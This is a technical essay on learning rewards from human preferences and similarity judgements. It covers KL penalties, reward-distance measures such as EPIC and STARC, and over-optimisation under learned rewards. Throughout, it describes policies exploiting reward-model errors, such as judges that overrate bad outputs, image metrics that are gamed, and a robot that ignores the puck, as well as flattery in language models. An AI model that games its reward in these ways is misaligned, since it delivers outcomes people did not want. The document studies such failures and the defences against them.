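Doubling the rewards raises the weight of D relative to C from e⁴, about 55, to e⁸, about 2,981. This makes little difference in the table because D was already dominant. But suppose the reference policy gives C 99.9% of the time and D 0.1% of the time. The trained policy then gives D about 5% of the time with the original rewards and 75% with the doubled ones. Halving λ would have the same effect, so a developer who doesn't know the scale of the reward doesn't know how strong the penalty is relative to it.

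Skalse and colleagues find the same sensitivity in policies that receive a bonus for randomness. Shaping and S′-redistribution don't change these policies, but scaling the reward by a positive constant can.

Limiting the KL divergence instead of fixing λ avoids the problem, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy within the limit has the highest expected reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that every policy that is optimal under such a limit is also optimal under a KL penalty with some weight. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the penalty weight during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which should remove most of the effect of scale.

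This doesn't help if each prompt has its own unknown scale, as happens when people answer noiseless triplets about one prompt at a time. Suppose two prompts have the same true rewards and reference policy, but the learned rewards are twice as large for the second. With λ = 1, the policy in the example would produce D 5% of the time for the first prompt and 75% for the second. A limit on the average KL divergence across prompts would still let the policy move further from the reference policy on the second prompt.

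The third row of the table shows that spacing can matter under a penalty even when outcomes are certain. With learned rewards of 0, 6, 6.5 and 7, the policy gives B or C almost half the time, because their learned rewards are nearly as high as D's. Its average true reward is still above the reference policy's 2.75. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves in general that a learned reward with the right order is enough to improve on the reference policy. However, the right order isn't enough to find the best balance between reward and penalty.

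*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that measuring the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, instead of the reverse, has the same effect on the optimal policy as keeping the usual penalty and replacing each reward with a strictly increasing, convex function of it. This function widens the gaps between high rewards relative to those between low rewards.

### Constants per prompt and per step

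Pairwise preferences determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant doesn't change the optimal policy, with or without a KL penalty. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a prompt multiplies all their weights by e⁵, and dividing by Z cancels this. The constant would matter if the policy could choose its prompts, for example if an agent decided which of several tasks to work on.

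The constant also has to count once per reply. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the reply and spread the KL penalty over its tokens, the pieces of text the model produces one at a time. If each token instead earned an extra 0.01, a 200-token reply would gain 2 and a 100-token reply only 1. With λ at 1, this would multiply the longer reply's weight relative to the shorter one's by 2.7.

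The same problem affects any task whose episodes can differ in length, such as the earlier one in which changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes the agent avoid its goal. Comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal such a change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that its standard method performed catastrophically in grid worlds with episodes of varying length unless a fix was added. It suggests this failure may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

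In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy if γ is below 1, because the constant is a form of potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at every step, which raises every policy's return by 10. This argument fails if episodes can end, because a final state must have a potential of 0.

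Comparing trajectory fragments of different lengths can identify the constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people follow the logistic rule and compare fragments of any length, their answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly. These comparisons include single steps against empty fragments, which show whether a step is better or worse than nothing.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

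Researchers who know the true reward in a test environment may want to measure how far a learned reward is from it, but subtracting one from the other is misleading. Multiplying rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 7 by 100 changes the numbers a lot but leaves the optimal policy the same, while negating rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 changes them very little and reverses the optimal policy.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that avoids this in two stages. It first removes shaping by adjusting each step's reward using averages over other steps:

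C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. For example, if shaping increases the potential of s, it lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′), so their difference doesn't change.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if one is a positive affine transformation of the other and 1 if it is a negative affine transformation. Our four replies involve a single choice from a single starting state, so only this second stage matters. The table compares the distance with the largest amount of true reward that could be lost by switching from one policy to another whose learned reward is at least as high.

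| Learned rewards | Distance from 0, 1, 3, 7 | Largest loss, as a share of the range from 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 11, 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 0, 6, 6.5, 7 | 0.40 | 71% |
| 0, −1, −3, −7 | 1 | 100% |

In the second row, the largest loss comes from switching from C to a 10% chance of D and a 90% chance of A. Both options have an average learned reward of 10, but the average true reward falls from 3 to 0.7. That loss is about a third of the range of the true reward, even though the two rewards imply the same answers to all twelve triplets.

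Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the optimal policy under the learned reward is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K depends on how well the sampled steps cover those that the optimal policies take. If the samples are spread evenly over 100 states and 4 actions, K could be as high as 40,000. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 6.4 million times the distance times ‖R‖. So although regret goes to zero as the distance does, a small measured distance may guarantee very little in practice.

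Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also object to measuring regret against ‖R‖, which can be large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. Their alternative removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One version fixes a policy, such as acting at random, and computes V(s), the expected return from each state under that policy. It replaces each step's reward with the average of

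R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the possible next states. It then divides the adjusted reward by a measure of its size and computes an ordinary distance.

A STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the most true return that can be lost by switching to a policy whose learned return is at least as high. As a share of the difference in true return between the best and worst policies, this maximum loss is at most a constant times the distance, and at least a smaller constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance that gives both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

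Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC and 0.87 for a version that measured size differently. In a simulated robot arm, STARC ranked four altered rewards correctly by their distance from the original, but it estimated a distance of 0.90 for one that differed only by shaping, whose true distance was 0. They think the estimate adds up the sizes of random errors that should cancel.

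These distances are also hard to estimate when few steps have known rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates the learned reward on steps it was not trained on, where its values may be inaccurate. The paper's distance, DARD, uses the environment's rules to concentrate on steps closer to possible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable steps between squares. A robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

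In an example with eight states, removing the shaping should always leave the same reward. EPIC's adjusted reward didn't vary when the data covered every step, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The SRRD distance adds terms so that the potentials cancel with fewer samples. Its worst-case error from leftover shaping is provably a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, if almost no steps are missing among those that follow the environment's usual course.

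In one experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. But SRRD removes only shaping, so two rewards that differ by S′-redistribution could still look different. Nyanhongo and colleagues prefer SRRD to STARC because computing V can take about as much computation as training a policy, and these distances are meant to avoid that training.

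A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't measure the distance to it, but they could fit several rewards to the same triplet answers and measure the distances between those rewards. If the distances are large, the answers are compatible with rewards that differ in ways that affect the policy.

### What removes each ambiguity

In the table, "plain maximisation" means training without a KL penalty. The remedies for reflection and spacing assume that distance means difference in reward, unless they rely only on preferences.

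| Ambiguity | Feedback that leaves it open | Effect on the policy | Label or assumption that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Pairwise preferences or triplets within prompts | None, unless the policy can choose its prompts | Comparisons between prompts on one scale, if needed |
| A constant for each step | Comparisons of segments of equal length | Can reverse the goal if episodes differ in length | Comparisons of different lengths with a known link, or a fixed episode length |
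| Potential-based shaping with equal starting potentials | Comparisons of whole trajectories | None | None needed |
| One overall scale | Dense noiseless triplets, or either kind of answer when the link's steepness is unknown | None in plain maximisation, but changes the strength of a KL penalty | A known link, or a limit on KL divergence |
| A separate scale for each prompt | Dense noiseless triplets within prompts | Under a KL penalty, the policy moves too far on some prompts and too little on others | A known link, or triplets that connect the prompts |
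| Reflection | Triplets | Chooses the worst reply instead of the best | One reliable preference, or one per prompt if no triplets connect them |
| Any monotone change | Noiseless pairwise preferences | Keeps the best certain outcome, but can change choices between gambles and the balance under a KL penalty | A known link, choices between gambles, or dense triplets |
| Limited changes in spacing | Noiseless triplets about a few replies | The same, but the answers settle some gambles | Replies that fill the gaps, a known link, or choices between gambles |
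| Any reward at all | Triplets about overall similarity | Could choose any reply | Preferences or ratings, with an assumption linking similarity to reward |
| The location of the ideal point | Triplets, under the ideal-point model | Can change which reply is best | Preferences that locate the ideal |
| How fast reward falls with distance from the ideal | Triplets and noiseless preferences | Can change choices between gambles and the balance under a KL penalty | Choices between gambles, or a known link for preferences |
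| Rewards for steps that are impossible in training | Comparisons of possible trajectories | None until the environment changes | Feedback from the new environment |

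## What is needed beyond identification before optimising

A reward model fitted to real answers has errors as well as ambiguities, and training favours the outcomes that the model overestimates. So even after removing every ambiguity that matters, a developer needs to know how much these errors could reduce the true reward.

We can call a learned reward *safe to optimise* if training on it can't end in a policy with more regret than the developer accepts. Let Π be the set of policies that training can reach, such as all policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy, and let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π. The learned reward is safe to within ε if

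J(best policy in Π) − J(π̂) ≤ ε

for every policy π̂ that training on the learned reward could produce. Safety in this sense depends on the optimiser as well as the reward, because a stronger optimiser reaches more policies.

### Accurate on average, costly to optimise

Identification is about what could be learned from unlimited answers about the outcomes people compare. But a trained policy depends on a model fitted to limited answers, and it may produce outcomes that nobody compared.

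Suppose 1,000 replies have a true reward of 3 and one reply has a true reward of 5. A fitted model estimates each reward with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The model scores the best reply above a randomly chosen ordinary one 92% of the time, but it gives the best reply the highest score of all 1,001 only about 12% of the time. Usually the top score goes to an ordinary reply that the model overestimates by about 3.

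The loss in this example is at most 2, but losses can be much larger if the reward model overestimates bad outcomes, even when its average error is tiny. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which a language model almost always gives a good output (true reward 0) and rarely a bad one (true reward −1). An automated judge scores good outputs correctly but gives bad ones a positive score.

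Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad before training and the judge gives them a score of 1. The judge's average squared error is then only 0.004. The table shows what happens if we train the model on the judge's scores with a KL penalty of weight λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The same judge is fairly safe for choosing the best of 8 outputs, because only 0.8% of samples of that size contain a bad output. But 63% of samples of 1,000 outputs contain at least one, and the judge then always chooses a bad output.

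Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that explains why the average error is misleading:

regret ≤ C · V / (2λ).

Regret here includes the KL penalty. V is the variance of the judge's error over the outputs used to measure that error. It is a variance because an error that is the same for every output doesn't change the trained policy. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability in the sample used to measure V. This maximum is taken across training on the judge, on the true reward and on any weighted average of the two.

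With λ = 0.1 in our example, V is about 0.004 but C is about 960, because training makes each bad output about 960 times more likely. The bound is therefore about 19, which is too large to be useful when the true rewards differ by only 1. The actual regret is 1.6, including the penalty. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that if the model can't represent the true reward exactly, poor coverage can, in the worst case, turn a small prediction error into a large regret whatever learning method the developer uses.

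More comparisons don't necessarily lead to a good policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study Bradley-Terry preferences when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the fitted weights converge to the true ones, but they also construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make.

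These results are compatible because the measure of convergence weights each difference between outcomes according to how often people compared them. Suppose people compare replies B and C thousands of times but compare A with B only once. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, A has about a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. When it does, the best-fitting reward for A is as high as the fitting method allows, so the policy produces A instead of C and loses 3 units of reward. Further comparisons of B and C don't correct this.

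### Preference rewards under optimisation

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes as training moves a policy away from its starting point. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its preferences, and optimised a policy against the second model. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then peaked and fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

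The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem also appears outside reinforcement learning, both when developers train a language model directly on preferences and when they only use a reward model to choose among finished replies. It can begin before training has gone through the data once.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theoretical model, replies have independent, bell-shaped rewards with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can improve on the reference policy by no more than

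σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

KL divergence and the information in the comparisons each limit how much a policy can raise the reward. With a KL divergence of K, no policy can raise the average of bell-shaped rewards by more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other replies, so the policy can at best choose the best of those 2pM, and the expected reward of the best of n replies grows only as √(log n).

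If every reply is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.8σ. Using 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises this limit by 37%, to 5.2σ. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be about log(pM), since a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they used the trained models to choose the best of up to 8,192 replies. They recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of replies.

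For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this model show that returns diminish very quickly but can't distinguish between the two logarithmic rules. The tests on the larger models favoured √(log M). Nobody has yet tested the rule on people's preferences. The researchers only selected or reweighted replies from the reference policy, so they didn't test policies trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn to produce replies the reference policy almost never gives.

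Limited data isn't the only source of error. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that Bradley-Terry training itself learns some pairs much more slowly than others. A reward model usually turns each reply into a long list of numbers h, its representation, and a final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. When the model trains on a chosen reply w and a rejected reply l, the size of the change to the final layer's weights is proportional to

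(1 − P) · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct preference. The first factor is the prediction error, which should determine how much the model learns. The second is the distance between the two representations. Xie and colleagues show that it also limits the changes to the rest of the network.

Suppose the representations of the earlier instructions, to take or not to take a medicine with alcohol, are only 0.1 apart. If the model ranks them wrongly by a reward difference of 2, the product is 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.09. If another two replies have representations 2 apart and the model ranks them correctly by the same reward difference, the product is 0.12 × 2 = 0.24. The model therefore changes almost three times as much in response to the pair it already ranks correctly.

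Bradley-Terry reward models therefore depend on a distance too, but one that no one judged. A model might still learn to separate the two instructions with unlimited training, but when training is limited, its remaining errors tend to be between near-identical replies, such as a correct solution and one with a single logical mistake.

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which divides each pair's contribution by the distance between its two responses' representations, relative to a running average of that distance. They trained two base models on each of two datasets of 80,000 preferences and tested them on RewardBench. The pairs in RewardBench's reasoning category have the closest representations.

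| Base model and training data | Reasoning, standard → NormBT | Average of all categories, standard → NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% → 80.7% | 72.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% → 76.9% | 75.2% → 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% → 80.7% | 78.6% → 80.1% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1% → 74.6% | 80.3% → 81.5% |

Accuracy fell slightly in some other categories. For the Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback, each reward model was also used to choose among up to 402 replies, and a larger reward model scored NormBT's choices higher. This suggests that the correction helps under moderate optimisation, but the scores again came from a reward model rather than from people.

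### Learned distances under optimisation

Researchers have used distances learned from triplets as training targets for years, most often for images. LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how different two images look by passing both through an image-recognition network and computing the distance between their representations. Zhang and colleagues fitted its weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted images was closer to an original, a triplet comparison anchored at the original.

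Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested LPIPS and other image metrics as optimisation targets in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They started from random noise or a compressed copy of an image and changed the pixels to minimise the measured distance from the original. A metric that is safe to optimise should lead back to the original, or at least to an image that looks like it.

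Scores improved greatly on all 17 metrics in this test. But optimising many of them produced an image that looked worse than the starting point, often with visible artefacts peculiar to the metric. Ding and colleagues explain that these metrics discard information, so they map many different images to the same point in the space where they measure distance. Optimising four metrics that Ding and colleagues describe as keeping different images distinct did recover the original.

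They then trained a separate neural network to optimise each of 11 metrics, including LPIPS, on each of four tasks: removing noise, sharpening blurred images, increasing resolution and compressing images. Twenty-five people compared the results. LPIPS and DISTS, a similar metric, did best on every task except removing noise, where networks trained on them sometimes left noise in smooth areas, apparently because the metrics scored it as texture.

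So a distance learned from triplets can be a good target, at least for networks that start from a real image and have a narrow task. But predicting people's judgements well did not guarantee that a metric would be a good target. MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, predicts people's ratings in existing datasets far better than the average difference between pixels does. When Ding and colleagues trained networks on each metric, people's judgements showed no significant difference between the two on any of the four tasks. The pixel difference also did better than many of the more sophisticated metrics.

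The failures show how optimisation exploits a particular metric. GMSD, for example, measures how much the distortion varies across an image, so an image with severe but uniform distortion gets a perfect score. Ordinary test images may contain no such distortion, so GMSD can still predict people's ratings of them well.

Robotics researchers use distances in a similar way. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) trains a representation on about 220,000 short videos of people handling objects. One version uses triplets labelled by the timing of the video frames instead of by human judgement. A frame from almost the same moment as the anchor counts as closer to it than a frame from a clearly different moment. The robot's reward is minus the distance between its current camera image and an image of the goal.

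In one task, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target. With only the distance as its reward, the robot quickly learned to match the arm's position in the goal image, but it ignored the puck. An arm's position is a very good guide to how much time separates two video frames, so a representation trained on timing can give little weight to anything else. A drawer-opening task failed in the same way until the researchers added an image of an intermediate goal.

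The distance was more useful alongside a reward for success than on its own. In the pushing task, a robot rewarded only for success needed ten times as many training steps as one that also received the distance reward. The distance reward alone was enough for a simpler task, closing a drawer. Scores on videos held back from training didn't predict how well the robots learned, so the researchers couldn't use them to choose the best version of the distance, as they had hoped to do.

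### Whether a known target makes a reward safer

A reward model trained on preferences has no known maximum, so an overestimated bad outcome can score higher than every good one. A distance-based reward appears to avoid this problem. If the reward is −d(x, g), where g is a target the person approves of, then g already has the highest possible reward of 0, so no error can make a bad outcome score higher than g.

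But a bad outcome can score the same as the target. In the pushing task, suppose the arm and the puck should both be at position 5, but the encoder (the network that produces the representation) records only the arm's position. An outcome with the arm at 5 and the puck still at 0 then has a distance of zero from the target. It receives the maximum learned reward even though the task has failed, so the reward does not favour moving the puck. The maximum on the learned reward therefore does not limit the loss of true reward.

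The argument works if the Lipschitz bound holds around the target. With L = 5, for example, a policy that reaches a distance of 0.1 loses at most 0.5 compared with the target. If the encoder maps a bad outcome to the same point as the target, no value of L satisfies the bound.

An encoder that keeps all outcomes distinct is enough only if the policy can reach the target. The average pixel difference between two images is zero only when they are identical, but Ding and colleagues found that networks trained to sharpen images by minimising it produced blurred results. The input doesn't fully determine the original image, so the network keeps its expected error low by producing something close to an average of the possible originals. When the policy can't reach the target, the result depends on how the distance ranks the imperfect outcomes that remain.

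The argument for a known target therefore depends on conditions that the target itself doesn't guarantee. A preference-based reward can also have a maximum if the developer limits its output, and it can also give that maximum to bad outcomes. The main advantage of a target is that a developer can take the outcomes that the trained policy places closest to it and ask people whether they are as good as the target. RAPL, which rewards closeness to a preferred video, uses preferences to train its encoder, which also lowers the risk of rewarding bad outcomes.

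### Coverage of reachable outcomes

The examples above suggest several further assumptions that could make a learned reward safe to optimise. One is coverage, meaning that the outcomes people have judged include enough of those the trained policy might produce. With coverage, a small average error in the learned reward limits regret. If no outcome is more than ten times as likely under any reachable policy as in the data, then the average size of the error under those policies is at most ten times that in the data.

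Developers of language models can estimate coverage because a language model assigns a probability to every reply. They can sample replies from the trained policy and divide each reply's probability under that policy by its probability under the policy that supplied the training data. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives one measure of coverage, the χ²-divergence, which depends on the average ratio rather than the largest. A sample can miss a rare reply with an extreme ratio, so limiting how far the policy can move is more reliable than measuring coverage afterwards.

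A developer can also improve coverage by choosing which outputs people judge. Labelling typical outputs is inefficient if the judge's errors are rare. In the case Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse, suppose 100 different bad outputs together make up 0.1% of what the model produces, and a label corrects the judge's score only for the labelled output. With λ = 0.1, their theorem implies that even after 71,000 labels on typical outputs, the trained model would, with 95% probability, still give bad outputs more than 70% of the time.

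Their alternative, *envelope sampling*, considers all true rewards that are reasonably close to the judge's scores. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training on any of these rewards would give that output, then samples outputs in proportion to those probabilities. In the same case, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct every bad output with 95% probability. In experiments on drafting clinical notes and on a language model's tendency to flatter users, labelling typical outputs left the problem in place, while the same procedure with envelope sampling reduced it. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. A real reward model would generalise from labelled outputs to similar ones, which could make typical labels more useful than the theorem suggests.

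When the distance is learned, people need to answer triplet questions about outcomes near those the policy reaches. During training, a developer can add the policy's own outcomes to the triplets and check whether the existing embedding predicts the new answers.

### An error bound that holds everywhere

Coverage is unnecessary under a stronger assumption, that the learned reward is within e of the true reward for every reachable outcome after we remove any harmless constant. The policy with the highest average learned reward then has a regret of at most 2e. Its learned reward is at least as high as the best policy's, and the learned reward can overstate the chosen policy's true reward by at most e and understate the best policy's by at most e. For example, if A, B, C and D have true rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 7, any e below 2 guarantees that the policy gives D.

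No random sample can confirm this assumption, because a single exception would make it false. A better test is to search for exceptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows how to do this for learned simulators, which predict how an environment responds to an agent. It proves that an agent rewarded for the simulator's prediction error learns the policy for which the simulator is most misleading. Collecting data from that policy improves the simulator where it is weakest.

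A developer could apply the same idea to rewards by fitting two models to the same answers and training a policy to find outcomes on which they disagree. People could then judge those outcomes. This search would miss errors that both models share, and finding no errors wouldn't prove there are none. But unlike measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons, the search tests the reward model under optimisation.

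### A calibrated map from distance to value

Triplets don't show how fast value falls with distance from a target, so a developer who relies on them also needs a calibrated map from distance to value. Suppose the target is worth 10 and people's ratings show that outcomes within a distance of 1 are worth at least 7. A policy that always stays within that distance then loses at most 3 relative to the target. The developer can also use the map to weigh gambles and to set the strength of a KL penalty.

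To test the map, a developer can choose several distances from the target and, at each one, collect outcomes that differ from the target in different ways, such as soups that are too salty and soups that are too thick. If people value outcomes at the same distance very differently, value doesn't depend on distance alone, and no single map will be accurate. The test should include outcomes from a trained policy, because a map that works for ordinary outcomes can fail when training reduces the measured distance without improving the result. In the pushing task, distance might be strongly related to value across ordinary successes and failures, while the trained robot reaches a very small distance and leaves the puck behind.

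### Pessimism under uncertainty

If some errors remain, a developer can make the policy avoid outcomes whose rewards are uncertain. A *pessimistic* method trains the policy on the lowest reward that is consistent with the data rather than on the best estimate. In the earlier example, reply A won its only comparison, so its estimated reward is high but its lowest plausible reward is very low. The policy therefore gives reply C, which people have compared many times.

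Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism solves the problem in their four-action example, where regret now falls in proportion to 1/√n with the number of comparisons n. Their general bound requires the data to cover the best policy, but not every policy that training could reach. If the data doesn't cover the best policy, the pessimistic policy still does nearly as well as any policy the data does cover. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate by more than a constant factor.

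A pessimistic policy avoids good outcomes that people have rarely judged. If D is the best reply but appears in only one comparison, the policy will probably not give it. The guarantee also becomes much weaker when rewards can be large, because large gaps are hard to measure. If rewards can range from -7 to 7, the bound contains a factor of about 1,100.

With learned distances, the lower Lipschitz bound gives a pessimistic reward. With L = 2, the lentil soup's reward was between 1 and 4, so a pessimistic policy would use 1. This keeps the policy close to outcomes that people have rated highly, but it protects against bad outcomes only if L is large enough and the distance is accurate.

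For neural networks, the lowest plausible reward is hard to compute, so developers use approximations. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as one, because it keeps the policy near outcomes that the training data probably cover. Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the score when they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. We would expect this if the models share some errors because they learned from the same data.

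To test whether a method is pessimistic enough, a developer can collect new ratings and count how often the true reward is below the method's lower limit. If the limit should hold 95% of the time, it should fail for about one outcome in twenty. Like the other tests, this one is informative only if the outcomes come from the optimised policy, because a limit that holds for typical replies could fail for almost all the replies that training selects.

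### Fresh preferences during training

The developer can also pause training and ask people about the policy's current outcomes. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe this as the usual defence against over-optimisation. In each round, the developer collects new comparisons, retrains the reward model and continues training the policy. The developer needs less foresight than with the other remedies, because training makes the important errors common enough to notice. In the example with λ, a sample of 50 outputs from the original model would contain a bad one about 5% of the time. Once training has raised the share of bad outputs to 13%, a sample of 50 would almost certainly contain one.

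A simple check is to have people compare the current policy's outcomes with those of an earlier version. If the learned reward is still rising but people have begun to prefer the earlier outcomes, the developer should stop and return to the earlier version. About 400 comparisons measure each version's share of wins to within roughly 5 percentage points. People have to judge which outcome is better, not which outcomes are alike.

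Fresh preferences are expensive because each round requires new labels and another training run. They also help only if annotators can recognise the bad outcomes. If annotators overlook an error, they will approve the outcomes that the reward model overestimates, and retraining will reinforce the mistake. The policy also has to produce a bad outcome before anyone can judge it. This is acceptable for a draft reply or a simulated robot, but a real robot or an agent with access to other people's systems could do harm before anyone checks the outcome. Its developer would have to rely more on pessimism and on limiting what the policy can reach.
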